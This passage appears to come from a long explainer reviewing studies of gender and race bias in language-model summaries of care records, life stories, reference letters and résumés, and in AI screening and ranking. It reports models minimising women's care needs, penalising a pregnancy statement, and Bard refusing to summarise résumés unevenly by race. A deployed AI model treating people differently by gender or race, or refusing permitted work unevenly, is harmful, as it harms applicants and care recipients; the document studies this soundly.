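For men, Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms, 8% more mental-health terms and 10% more physical-appearance terms. All three differences were statistically significant, and none of Llama 3's were. BART used about 6% more subjective language for men, and T5 showed no significant difference on any theme.

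Counting individual words gave the most detailed results. Rickman counted a word as used differently for men and women only if it passed two statistical tests, one on the overall totals and one that compared versions of the same record. 34 words passed both tests in Gemma's summaries, 21 in BART's, two in T5's and none in Llama 3's. Gemma used "unable" (373 times for men, 276 for women), "complex" (167 for men, 105 for women) and "disabled" (18 for men, one for women) more often for men. It used "despite" more often for women (753 times, compared with 478 for men), often to say that a woman was managing despite her impairments.

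In one pair of summaries, the man has a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility, while the woman with the same record is "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. In another, the man's summary names delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's refers to "subsequent health complications". Many of the women's summaries open by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs"), while the men's begin with the person, which is why the word "text" appears 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men.

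Gemma also used "able" more often for men than for women (848 times against 689), and "happy" too (387 against 272). These differences don't fit the idea that Gemma made men sound needier. Part of the pattern is that Gemma wrote about men more directly, whether the news was good or bad.

BART's summaries for men and women tended to differ in which facts they kept. Both versions of one summary include the person's claim not to need support, but only the woman's adds that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs." Across all its summaries, BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men. The difference is not statistically significant, but Rickman points out that a single sentence like the one quoted could influence the professional who reads it.

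A fact that appears in only one version may have been left out of the other or invented. Rickman checked every summary against its source for 54 medical terms, about 1.6 million checks in all, and found 18 invented terms, 11 of them for women. Gemma had therefore mostly left out women's conditions rather than invented men's.

### How far the care results can be trusted

The average differences are small. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, with an average of 4.07 physical-health terms for men and 3.89 for women, or one extra term in every five or six summaries. The word "complex" appears about one extra time in every 60 summaries for men. Some pairs differ far more, but a reader who saw only the printed examples would overestimate how often this happens.

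Llama 3 also helped make the test by correcting the spelling and punctuation of every record and then writing a version with the gender changed. Ignoring gendered words, Rickman discarded pairs whose two versions differed in the number or length of their sentences. This check could miss one ordinary word being swapped for another, though the terms on his theme lists appeared equally often in both versions. All four models received the same pairs, so a faulty swap is unlikely to explain a gap that appears in Gemma's output but not in Llama 3's.

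Llama 3 may have benefited from summarising text in its own style, which is harder to rule out. A repeat on about 400 synthetic case notes gave the same pattern for both models, but language models had written those notes too.

The statistics have two weaknesses. The test on themes treats every word as separate evidence, although six summaries of one record share much of their content, so it overstates how certain the differences are. The test on individual words is stricter because it also compares versions of the same record. The second weakness is that Rickman compared totals and averages, and generated only one summary for each combination of record, gender, model and length limit. His results therefore rule out a large group disparity in Llama 3 but not symmetric instability, where changes in both directions cancel out.

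The models are also old and small. Gemma has 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 has 8 billion. Google responded that the study had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was current, according to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*. This is a fair objection to applying the figures to a current product, but it doesn't show that later versions are better. A model's release date is also a poor guide to its fairness, since two models of the same generation gave opposite results in the study.

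### What it would take to change someone's care

Rickman measured the wording of summaries, not care decisions. For the wording to change the care a woman receives, her council would have to use a model with a bias like Gemma's, and the care manager would have to rely on the summary instead of opening the record. The milder wording would then have to lower the manager's estimate of her need enough to move her below an eligibility threshold or down a waiting list. Finally, the in-person assessment would have to fail to correct the mistake. Rickman expects an assessment to reduce the effect but thinks it optimistic to assume that the effect would disappear.

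Little is known about most of these steps. According to LSE, more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which ones. As with a hiring cut-off, people near the threshold face the greatest risk.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people absorb a model's framing. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students to write a career plan for a person described in a short biography, in which only the name and pronouns varied by gender. The researchers scored each plan by its share of *agentic* sentences, which present someone as independent and driven by goals. When students had no AI help, plans for men scored 0.117 higher than plans for women. When they used an assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to stereotype, the gap was 0.242, almost entirely because plans for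 women became less agentic. With a neutrally instructed assistant, the gap was 0.032, too small to distinguish from zero.

So a biased assistant can change how people describe someone, and a neutral one may help. But these students were writing with the assistant and could borrow its sentences, while a care manager reads a summary and makes a decision. The assistant's bias was also deliberate and strong. To test directly whether biased summaries affect care decisions, an experiment could give care managers Gemma's paired summaries and ask how many hours of support each person needs.

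### Life stories and medical reports

Interviews contain many signs of who someone is besides a name or title, including how the person talks. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small open models summarise 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. The models also had to list each person's core values.

Only one part of the study holds the record constant. The researchers had the models summarise each interview with and without a sentence giving the speaker's race and gender, such as "Black man", and compared the values listed. When that sentence was included, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among Black men's values. One Llama model listed "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women, and another listed "perseverance" less often for Black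 women.

The researchers tested about 20 values for each of four groups, so a few significant results were likely by chance in each model. The result for Black men is more convincing because a similar drop appeared in all three models, although the exact value varied. However, each person's story appeared only with their own label, so the comparison shows the effect of adding "Black man" to Black men's stories, but not what would happen if the same stories were attributed to white speakers.

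The other comparisons are between different people. For example, Subbiah and colleagues found that Llama summaries of white men's stories shifted towards more positive language, which might be bias or might reflect the stories those men told. Psychology researchers who read eight of the interviews in full found racial stereotypes in some summaries of Black speakers and in none of those of white speakers, but each group had only four people.

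They also found serious errors that were evident without comparing groups. One summary left out a brother's death, and another omitted a woman's account of childhood sexual abuse. A Black interviewee recalled having few positive experiences with white people while growing up, and a model summarised this as "hatred for white people".

The medical evidence also comes from comparing different people's records. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation* (2025) compares generated medical reports and summaries with reference texts. By word overlap, the generated texts were closer to the references for female, young and Black patients than for male, older and white patients. The gaps for age and race reversed when the comparison counted clinical findings instead. Some patients may have simpler scans or clearer notes, so these figures can't show how a model would treat the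 same record under another name.

Most controlled tests of summaries have varied gender, and results for gender may not carry over to race. When Steen and Markert repeated their news test with names associated with Black and white Americans, most models again showed little inclusion bias, but one version of BART scored 0.17 in favour of the Black-associated names. In résumé summaries, Seshadri and colleagues found differences by race in most models but almost none by gender.

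### Reference letters

Models have more freedom when writing a reference letter than when writing a summary, and early studies found plenty of gendered language in the letters. According to Hossain and colleagues, Wan and others showed this in 2023 using biographies that differed only in gender. The models' letters presented men as more agentic and women as more *communal*, meaning warm and cooperative.

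Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, used ChatGPT-3.5 to generate 1,400 letters for 200 common American names. The prompts contained little information, for example only a name and the fact that the person wanted a research position. Letters for women used more words for social relationships in five of six prompts, and more communal or doubt-raising language in four. Agentic language was more common for men in some prompts and for women in others. Because the model had to invent nearly the whole letter, these results show which associations it uses when it has almost no facts. They probably overstate the differences it would produce from a detailed résumé.

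A later test by Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, found a much smaller gender difference. They gave ChatGPT-5.0 thirty descriptions of an applicant for surgical training, using each description once with the name Hannah and once with the name Eric. Agentic words made up 2.11% of the women's letters and 2.15% of the men's, and communal words made up 0.86% and 0.88%. Three of the 30 language measures, including personal pronouns, differed significantly, while chance alone would produce one or two significant differences.

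Mao and colleagues conclude that the letters contain systematic gender differences, but their data only weakly support this. None of the three differences would remain statistically significant after the correction for multiple tests that Kaplan and colleagues used. When Mao and colleagues replaced both names with "Alex" and changed only the pronouns, all three differences disappeared and a different one appeared, in words for helping others. With 30 pairs, the study could reliably detect only medium or large effects, so a small bias remains possible.

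The instructions given to a model can matter more than the model itself. Before involving any students, Hossain and colleagues had Llama 3.3 write career plans on its own, 400 for each gender under each set of instructions. When it was told to rely on a person's experience and skills and avoid stereotypes, its plans had agentic scores of 0.61 for men and 0.59 for women, which did not differ significantly. Under the stereotyping instructions, the men's score hardly changed and the women's fell to 0.29. A fairness test of a summariser has to use the employer's or council's actual prompt, because a result for the same model under different instructions may not apply.

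## What happens when a model scores the summary instead of the original?

Average differences between groups mostly shrink or disappear. In three experiments, models judged people from an original document and then from a model's summary of it, and all three found less group bias with the summary. In two of them, the most likely reason is that the summary no longer showed who the person was. Only the largest experiment also compared individual applications, and it found that a name in the original could still change the score even when the summary left it out. Rickman's study of care records examined the wording of the summaries but not scores based on them.

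### A pregnancy statement that survived the summary

The oldest experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because its models date from 2023. *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023) used 334 real résumés for jobs in IT, teaching and construction. The researchers added names typical of Black and White Americans. To some versions they also added the sentence "Please note that I am currently pregnant," which few applicants would write. Other versions mentioned two years of parental leave or volunteering for a political party. GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude then answered yes or no to whether each résumé suited a job category. For résumés that did belong to the category, the researchers compared how often the models correctly answered yes for each group.

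With full résumés, no model showed a significant gap by race or gender, but Claude showed a large one for pregnancy. Adding a sentence about pregnancy lowered Claude's rate of correct answers by 28 percentage points in IT, 30 in teaching and 45 in construction.

Each model then summarised the résumés and classified its own summaries. GPT-3.5 kept the pregnancy statement in about 3% to 6% of its summaries, while Claude kept it in 80% to 94%. Across all three models, only one significant gap remained, for pregnancy when Claude classified teachers' résumés. Claude's answers depended on the pregnancy statement much less than before, even though most of its summaries kept it. The researchers also found little bias when they looked only at summaries that had kept the sensitive details.

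Veldanda and colleagues suggest that a summary makes it easier for a model to attend to what is relevant. Some of their other results suggest that the position of the statement matters. It originally came at the very end of the résumé, and when they placed it more strategically, Claude's gaps fell to 11, 17 and 28 points without a summary. Summarizing also moves the statement, usually into the middle of a work history. The researchers also added the sensitive statements to finished GPT-3.5 summaries and had Alpaca, a small open model, classify them. Alpaca was biased on pregnancy, parental leave and politics. It is a different model, so the comparison isn't clean, but brevity alone evidently doesn't prevent bias.

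The design also limits what the study can show about a pipeline. Each model judged only its own summaries, whereas an employer might combine models from different companies. The researchers also calculated their rates only from the summaries the models produced, and Bard often refused to write one. Among IT résumés with the pregnancy statement, it summarised 54% of those with White women's names and 78% of those with African American women's names.

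A summariser can filter out applicants by refusing to summarise their applications. If applications without a summary go no further, Bard's refusals alone produce an impact ratio of 54 / 78, or about 0.69, before a model scores any applicant. An employer would have to decide how to handle those applications without relying on the fairness figures, which cover only the remaining summaries.

### Hiding the person from the second model

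*Discrimination by LLMs*, by Willem Huijzer and Jieying Chen, tested how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o decided on 70 short requests, such as applications for a mortgage, a visa or a job. The models received each request in English and Dutch, with the person's age, gender and background varied. Some versions stated the gender and background, and others only implied them through a name. The researchers recorded the probability that the model would answer yes. They then had the models summarise the requests, masked the demographic words with a script and had the models decide again using the masked summaries.

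The direct decisions favoured women, younger people and African Americans. The table shows the effects when the request stated gender and background outright. Positive numbers mean a higher chance of a yes, and zero means no difference.

| Model and language | African American, direct | African American, from summary | Women, direct | Women, from summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 0.157 | 0.060 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
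| GPT-3.5, Dutch | 0.380 | 0.001 | 0.274 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o, English | 0.327 | −0.001 | 0.107 | −0.003 |
| GPT-4o, Dutch | 0.407 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.017 |

The comparison groups are European Americans and men. The numbers are changes in log odds, so a value of 0.407 multiplies the odds of a yes by about 1.5, and 0.074 multiplies them by about 1.08. None of the effects from summaries in this table was statistically significant.

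Models other than these two also show bias in direct decisions. In *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs*, Burema, Schuth and colleagues found some bias in the hiring decisions of all four models they tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were also sensitive to the prompt's wording.

Huijzer and Chen report one exception among the decisions on summaries, an advantage for 25-year-olds with GPT-3.5 in English. They place it among the requests with implicit mentions in the results section but among those with explicit mentions in the conclusion. The coefficients fit the conclusion somewhat better, though they don't settle which version is right. For 25-year-olds the coefficient is 0.081 with explicit mentions and 0.049 with implicit ones, but the largest age effect in either column is 0.102, for 45-year-olds with implicit mentions. The discrepancy matters little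 in practice because the two conditions differ in how the request conveys gender and background, while the effect concerns age. Chance alone would also produce about three significant results among the 64 coefficients, and the researchers suggest that this one may be a false positive.

The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show whether summarising itself removes bias. The direct decision used the original text with the demographic words visible, while the later decision used a summary with those words masked. Masking the words in the original would have removed their direct influence just as well. The experiment does show that, apart from the masked words, the summaries differed little between groups on average in their choice of facts or wording. Testing how summarising affects a biased judge would also require decisions on summaries with the demographic words left in.

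### One résumé under eight names

Nghiem and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026. They built 1,073 artificial résumés by combining anonymised career histories with task descriptions from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. Most résumés had five versions with different tasks, for a total of 5,118 versions. Four models summarised each version with each of three real job advertisements and eight names, one for each combination of gender (man or woman) and race or ethnicity (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian). The researchers ran every combination twice, which produced 982,656 summaries (5,118 × 3 × 8 × 4 × 2).

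The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. As in Keisha's pipeline, the summaries had three factual sentences followed by an evaluative one. Nearly all of them left out the name as instructed, and the researchers discarded the few that included part of it.

On average, the name made almost no difference to the text. Sentiment, for example, differed between groups by at most about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The larger differences were rare and appeared in the fourth sentence. For one chief executive's job, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" when the résumé had an Asian woman's name, and of "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" when the same résumé had a Black man's name. A classifier that scores agency from 0 to 1 gave these sentences 0.08 and 0.90, a gap that seems too large for the difference in wording.

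To find out whether names caused more of these large changes than chance did, the researchers calculated an *across-name to within-name ratio*:

1. They ran each résumé twice under the same name and measured how far the agency score of the fourth sentence moved. For each model they noted the size of change that only 5% of these reruns exceeded. For Gemma it was 0.169.
2. They compared summaries of the same résumé under different names and counted how many differences exceeded that size. For Gemma, when an Asian man's name replaced a White woman's, 9.6% did.
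3. They divided the second rate by the first. Here 9.6% / 5% gives a ratio of about 1.9, so large changes were nearly twice as common after a name swap as after a rerun.

That was Gemma's highest ratio for agency. The other models' highest ratios were 1.76 for Llama, 1.51 for Qwen and 1.06 for GPT-4o-mini. The changes went in each direction almost equally often. In the Gemma example, 4.6% of the comparisons had a large difference in favour of one name and 5.0% in favour of the other.

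GPT-4o-mini's ratio is near 1 because its scores already vary so much between reruns that swapping names adds little. It is not the steadiest of the four models. Its agency score changed at least slightly in 72% of reruns, compared with 23% for Gemma, and its average change after a name swap was also larger (about 0.08, compared with 0.05). A bad summary may matter just as much to an applicant whichever kind of variation caused it.

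Résumés with more past jobs were more prone to large changes, while those that matched the advertisement well were generally less so. This is a problem for employers because applicants who match imperfectly depend most on how a summary presents them.

### Counting the flips

GPT-4o-mini and Gemma then each rated competence, agency and overall fit from 1 to 10 for 5,000 sets of eight name variants. They scored each set under three conditions: the original résumé with its name, the evaluative sentence alone, and the full four-sentence summary. The models received no name in the last two conditions.

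The *flip rate* is the share of pairs of name variants that fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. Eight variants form 28 pairs. If *k* of the eight pass, each of those *k* can be paired with each of the 8 − *k* that fail, so

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{k(8-k)}{28}.$$

If four variants pass and four fail, the rate is 4 × 4 / 28, or 57%, the highest possible. If seven pass and one fails, it is 7 × 1 / 28, or 25%. If all eight pass or all fail, it is zero. The researchers then averaged the rate over the 5,000 sets.

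These are the results for overall fit, with summaries written by Gemma and a cut-off of 6:

| Judge | What it read | Average gap between highest and lowest score | Sets with any difference | Sets with a gap of 2 or more | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 47.4% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 0.74 | 57.1% | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 40.2% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
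| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 27.2% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 0.71 | 43.6% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 32.2% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

The 4.4% flip rate is a share of pairs, not of applications. Any set with a split result has a flip rate between 25% and 57%, so an average of 4.4% means the name could decide the outcome for between 8% and 18% of applications. When Gemma reads only the evaluative sentence, the range is 18% to 41%.

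Nghiem and colleagues write that the evaluative sentence "roughly doubles" the gap between the highest and lowest scores and triples the number of large disagreements, and that the full summary falls in between. The table only partly supports this. The gap doubled for Gemma but rose by 40% for GPT-4o-mini, and large disagreements became about two and a half times as common for both judges. The full summary falls in between for Gemma, but for GPT-4o-mini it produced a smaller gap and a lower flip rate than the résumé.

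Group bias followed a different pattern, shrinking when GPT-4o-mini scored summaries instead of résumés. When it read the résumés, Black and Hispanic women had the highest average fit score, 5.66, and White men the lowest, 5.50. The spread across the eight groups fell from 0.17 points to 0.04 with the evaluative sentence and 0.02 with the full summary. With the full summary, neither judge's scores differed significantly by group.

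When the judge saw only the evaluative sentence, the group differences nearly disappeared. The paper's text states that no test was significant when GPT-4o-mini judged these sentences, but this is true only of the sentences GPT-4o-mini had written. For those written by Gemma, small differences in competence and agency remained significant, and the difference in fit was also significant when Gemma was the judge. Gaps of 0.04 points are too small to matter much.

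The table suggests that scores were already unstable when the judges read résumés. GPT-4o-mini gave at least two different scores within nearly half of the sets, far more than a group gap of 0.17 points could explain. The full summary removed the group gap but left the instability about the same, slightly lower for one judge and slightly higher for the other. The paper's claim that the summary turns directional bias into symmetric instability therefore seems overstated. Only the evaluative sentence on its own made scores clearly less stable, which is a useful warning for any employer whose software displays a one-line verdict on each candidate.

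The original résumé is also a lenient baseline, because it still includes the name. If the employer had deleted the name first, the eight résumés would have been identical and their scores could have differed only through random variation.

Summaries also raised scores overall. GPT-4o-mini gave the résumés an average fit of about 5.6 and Gemma's full summaries of the same résumés about 7.0. An employer who switched from résumés to summaries and kept the cut-off at 6 would therefore pass many more people, and different applicants would be near the cut-off, where a small change in score could alter the result. The evaluative sentence produced more flips than the full summary at cut-offs between 4 and 8, so that finding doesn't depend on choosing 6.

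### Does the verdict colour the facts?

A full summary has three factual sentences and one evaluative sentence, so a judge model that reads all four could use the facts to correct the framing. To test this, Nghiem and colleagues selected the 10% of applications whose evaluative sentences varied most in agency across names. When GPT-4o-mini judged Gemma's full summaries, 15.2% of these applications had fit scores that differed by at least two points across names, compared with 5.1% of the rest. When the same judge read the résumés instead, the figures were 7.2% and 5.3%, so these applicants were not simply much harder to score.

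The researchers call this *anchoring*, meaning that one prominent judgment influences the assessment of everything around it. Large gaps affected 33.9% of these applications when the judge had only the evaluative sentence. Including the factual sentences lowered that rate, but it remained higher than the rate for other applications.

The effect was strong only for Gemma's summaries. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, 7.8% of the most variable applications had a large gap, compared with 6.1% of the rest. No judge in this experiment had both the résumé and the summary, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a scoring model could check the original. According to an appendix, the framing partly overrides the facts "even when the full resume is available", but "full" there refers to the four-sentence summary.

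The evaluative sentence also may not have caused the shift in scores. In all four models, the third factual sentence changed with the name at least as much as the evaluative one, measured by shared words. Most of those changes were probably accurate paraphrases. One of the researchers checked 50 factual sentences that software had flagged as poorly supported and found invented details in only three. But even an accurate paraphrase can affect a score. To isolate the effect of the evaluative sentence, a researcher could keep the three factual sentences fixed and swap only the fourth.

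More direct evidence comes from the condition in which the judge saw only the evaluative sentence. The more two such sentences differed in agency, the more their fit scores differed. For a gap as wide as the one in the chief executive example, the fitted model predicts an extra difference of about 1.2 points from GPT-4o-mini and 2.0 from Gemma. Agency and subjectivity together accounted for only 9% of the variation in score differences for one judge and 17% for the other, and the rest came from other differences in wording or from noise.

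### Is this discrimination or noise?

A sceptic could accept all of these numbers and still deny that they show discrimination. Language models can change their answers when a prompt changes trivially, so changing a name will change some answers too. If no group loses on average, the name is just another irrelevant detail that affects the model's output.

Nghiem and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. They found that name swaps mostly changed wording that was already unstable. In 57,808 sets of summaries, they checked whether the evaluative sentences that changed a lot under a name swap also changed a lot on a simple rerun. Depending on the model and the measure, 72% to 88% of the name-sensitive sets were also unstable on a rerun, compared with about 20% of all sets.

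Some of the remaining 12% to 28% comes from how changes are counted, not from the names themselves. Each set contains 28 pairs of names but only eight reruns, so name swaps have more chances to produce a large change even if names have no influence. GPT-4o-mini has the largest remainder, 28% for agency, although its ratio shows that swapping names has barely more effect than rerunning.

The sceptic can also question what the ratios for the other three models mean, because the experiment didn't include a swap between two names from the same group, the control Seshadri and colleagues used for retrieval. Nghiem and colleagues point out that swaps within a race caused fewer large changes than swaps between races, and that the difference in the names' length had no effect. They conclude that the demographic contrast matters rather than the spelling. But names within a race also shared a surname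 (both Black names ended in Washington, for example), so those swaps changed less of the text, and we can't tell from this evidence whether that or the demographic contrast explains the result.

One reply, based on counterfactual fairness, doesn't depend on averages. On this view, if Keisha's application would have passed under the name Claire, the fact that another applicant would have done better under the name Keisha doesn't make up for her loss.

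The reply is sound, but one pair of different scores doesn't prove a violation, because the definition compares probabilities. Suppose Keisha's application passes in 60 runs out of 100 whichever name it carries. A single run under each name will give opposite results 48% of the time, even though the model is fair by this definition. A researcher would need many runs for each applicant to show that the pass rate changes with the name. The ratios for Gemma, Llama and Qwen are evidence that the name affects the wording of some summaries. There is no such comparison for the hiring scores. Nghiem and colleagues report no flip rate for reruns, so nobody can tell how much of the 4.4% would remain if the names stayed the same.

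Nghiem and colleagues also draw on Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's work on when an arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects. They take from it that arbitrary variation tied to a protected attribute undermines the legitimacy of a process, even when no group loses. Creel and Hellman's own argument is narrower, holding that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is choosing badly, but applicants have no general right to an employer who pursues its own interests well.

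In their view, the wrong begins when one system makes the decisions for a large part of a job market, because the same flawed rule can then exclude the same person almost everywhere. A harm of that size needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks even if the system meets the usual standards of fairness between groups.

So it matters whether Keisha keeps losing. If hundreds of employers use the same summariser with the same settings, the same weak phrase could appear in her summary each time she applies. If the phrase changes with each run or each advertisement, she will lose some jobs and gain others by luck. Creel and Hellman recommend something similar, adding some randomness to widely used systems so that they don't all exclude the same people. The rerun check therefore weakens this argument for the harm, because the more the instability is noise, the less it resembles systematic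 exclusion. Every résumé was matched with three advertisements, so a researcher could check whether the same name lost each time.

Creel and Hellman treat race separately. Refusing a qualified applicant because of her race wrongs her, whether or not the refusal is rational. The sceptic and the critic therefore disagree mainly about whether the models respond to the race and gender that a name suggests or merely to different letters. On the present evidence, the flips show that these models measure people badly, but they are much weaker evidence that the models discriminate by race. A rejected applicant has reason to object either way, but reducing noise in a model's scores requires different changes from removing bias.

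### Newer models, real résumés and rival candidates

None of the three experiments included a model released after 2024, and most of the models in the largest experiment were small. The results give no reason to assume that newer models are steadier, though they may be. In every experiment the outcome depended on which model was used, and the anchoring effect almost disappeared when a different model wrote the summaries.

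Of the three studies, only the one by Veldanda and colleagues used real résumés, and those included statements that real applicants seldom make. A language model wrote the requests in *Discrimination by LLMs*, which averaged 120 words, and people then checked them. Nghiem and colleagues built résumés in which every job has four tasks copied word for word from O\*NET. They expect real résumés to produce more bias because they contain more hints of a person's group, so they describe their figures as a likely lower bound. That may be right for group bias, but it is less clear for instability, since longer résumés in their own data tended to have fewer large changes.

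All three also had models judge one document at a time, whereas employers choose among candidates. In tests described by Rozado (2026), models choosing between a man and a woman for the same job more often picked the résumé with the woman's name. When the models rated résumés one by one, men and women scored nearly the same. A preference too slight to change a whole-number score can still decide a choice between two people, so a summariser that looks harmless when candidates are scored separately could have a larger effect when the next stage ranks them.

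## How easily do rankings and shortlists change?

Rankings can change easily when candidates' scores are close. In one test of résumé retrieval, changing the name pushed nearly half of the top five résumés out of the top five. Replacing a name with another from the same demographic group had a similar effect, so most of this instability probably has little to do with race or gender. Models also favor some groups over others, but which groups they favor depends on the model and the decision.

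### Three ways to rank candidates

A retrieval stage ranks résumés without comparing any two candidates directly. The software usually measures how close each résumé's list of numbers is to the job advertisement's by *cosine similarity*:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{j}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{j}\rVert}$$

Here **r** is the résumé's list of numbers and **j** is the advertisement's. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the lists' overall size. A value close to 1 means the model represents the two texts in much the same way. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System*, embedding models are now the core of many ranking systems.

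Alternatively, a language model can score each application separately, and software can sort the scores. Whole-number scores often tie, so the employer needs another rule to separate the candidates. A model can also read two or more applications together and choose between them. This avoids ties, but it may force the model to choose between applications that differ only in the candidate's name. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that inconsistent pairwise choices can form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), which leaves no top candidate.

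Whichever method an employer uses, a shortlist with a fixed number of places depends on the order of the candidates, not on how far apart they are. Suppose five résumés compete for three places:

| Candidate | Similarity at first | After a change to Keisha's name |
|---|---|---|
| Amir | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Beth | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| Keisha | 0.709 | 0.707 |
| Daniel | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Ewa | 0.706 | 0.706 |

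Keisha's similarity falls by about 0.3%, enough to move her from third place to fourth. Daniel takes third place, although nothing in his application has changed. If his similarity had been 0.68, the same fall would not have changed her rank.

### What a new name does to the top five

Seshadri and colleagues tested four embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. They matched 154 LinkedIn job postings with 525 synthetic résumés, which a language model had written using real ones as examples, and 1,175 résumés from a public dataset. Every applicant had the surname Williams and a first name typical of Black women, Black men, White women or White men.

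Their *exclusion* metric takes the *n* résumés closest to a job posting, changes the name on each and counts how many no longer rank in the top *n*:

$$\text{exclusion}_n = \frac{\text{top-}n\text{ résumés that rank below } n \text{ after the change}}{n}$$

For the top five synthetic résumés, exclusion averaged 45.75%. Even with 100 places for 525 résumés, every model excluded more than 12%. Averaged across shortlist sizes, exclusion was about 32% for the synthetic résumés and 25% for the public ones, whether gender or race was changed. Seshadri and colleagues think the synthetic résumés were excluded more often because they came mostly from technology jobs and had similar content. That fits the example above, where Keisha lost her place because Daniel was so close behind.

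The exclusion rate of 45.75% covers only résumés that started in the top five, which can only stay or drop out. It doesn't count the résumés that replace them, so it doesn't mean that any group lost 45.75% of its places. Some of the original five probably made the list partly because the model happened to rank them higher with their original names, so almost any new name would tend to lower their rank.

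The researchers also added awards, clubs and volunteering that matched each identity. For example, Latoya Williams volunteered for Black Girls Code and Heather Williams for Girls Who Code. Exclusion rose by a further 16 percentage points when they changed an applicant from White to Black, but by only 3 points when they changed one from Black to White. Changing only the names would not have revealed this difference.

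### Bias or brittleness?

A model is *brittle* if its output changes a lot when an irrelevant detail changes. To measure brittleness, Seshadri and colleagues replaced names with others from the same demographic group that appear about as often in a large collection of text. These swaps excluded about as many résumés as changes of race or gender did. They also tested making ten small typing errors in each résumé or replacing its line breaks with spaces. These changes usually had less effect than a new name, but replacing the line breaks pushed 72.76% of résumés out of the top five in Mistral's model.

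Brittleness can't explain everything, though, because the direction of the swap also mattered. If names only shuffled the ranking at random, changing a man's name to a woman's would exclude about as many résumés as the reverse. In Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's excluded 63% of the top five, while the reverse excluded only 28%. The other three models excluded more résumés when a woman's name became a man's. Those three also excluded more when a White name became Black, while Mistral's excluded more when a Black name became White.

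In another comparison, the researchers put all four versions of every résumé into one pool and checked which group had the most places in the top 10%. With Cohere's model, White women led for 48% of job postings and Black men for 4%. With Mistral's, White men led for 73% and White women for 5%. But a group can lead by a single résumé, and for Cohere's model the imbalance was statistically significant in only 7% of individual postings. When the researchers grouped the postings by occupation, it was significant in 45% of occupations. They attribute this rise to the larger samples, not to a change in the bias.

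So these models are both brittle and biased. Seshadri and colleagues argue that the discriminatory impact is the same whatever the cause. That is true for the individual applicant, but an employer still needs to know the cause, because replacing Mistral's model with Cohere's, for instance, could reverse the gender bias without removing it.

An earlier study found a much more one-sided pattern. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe their 2024 test of three embedding models with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions. They selected the top 10% of résumés for each job and ran 27 statistical tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. White names had the advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men never had an advantage over White men.

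Those percentages are shares of tests and don't measure the size of the advantage. The White names were also about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black men's names, because the researchers wanted the names to reflect the US population. The models may therefore have ranked common names higher. Real applicants' names differ in the same way, so this would still cause harm.

### The summaries in the same study

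Seshadri and colleagues also had six language models summarise the résumés: GPT-4o, Command-R, Mixtral, Mistral Large and two versions of Llama. They measured each summary's reading ease, reading time, sentiment, subjectivity and *regard*, meaning how favourably it presents a person. For each measure and type of summary, they tested whether the average differed by the applicant's race or gender.

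Up to 20% of the tests found a significant difference by race, compared with 3% by gender. Mixtral had the highest average for race, at 16.76%, and Command-R showed no difference. In their discussion, the researchers describe a worst case across the two stages, in which retrieval excludes about 70% of candidates and the summaries then present 20% of the rest "in less preferable ways." This misuses the 20% figure, which is a share of statistical tests, not of candidates. The tests also counted differences in either direction, however small.

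Six HR professionals reviewed 200 pairs of summaries as a check on whether the measures matter to recruiters. The summaries in each pair were made to differ, for example in whether they gave numbers for the candidate's achievements. Four of the six preferred summaries with numbers, and one preferred summaries without them. Three slightly preferred an emphasis on individual impact over team contributions, and one strongly disliked it. All five measures detected the deliberate differences.

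This shows that the measures detect differences some recruiters care about, but not that recruiters would notice the much subtler differences a name causes. The study also can't show whether bias compounds across the two stages, because it tested them separately.

### Newer scoring models

Most recent models have small average race gaps when they score one candidate at a time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call applicants for a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a typically Black or White name. The study's design follows a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to large US employers.

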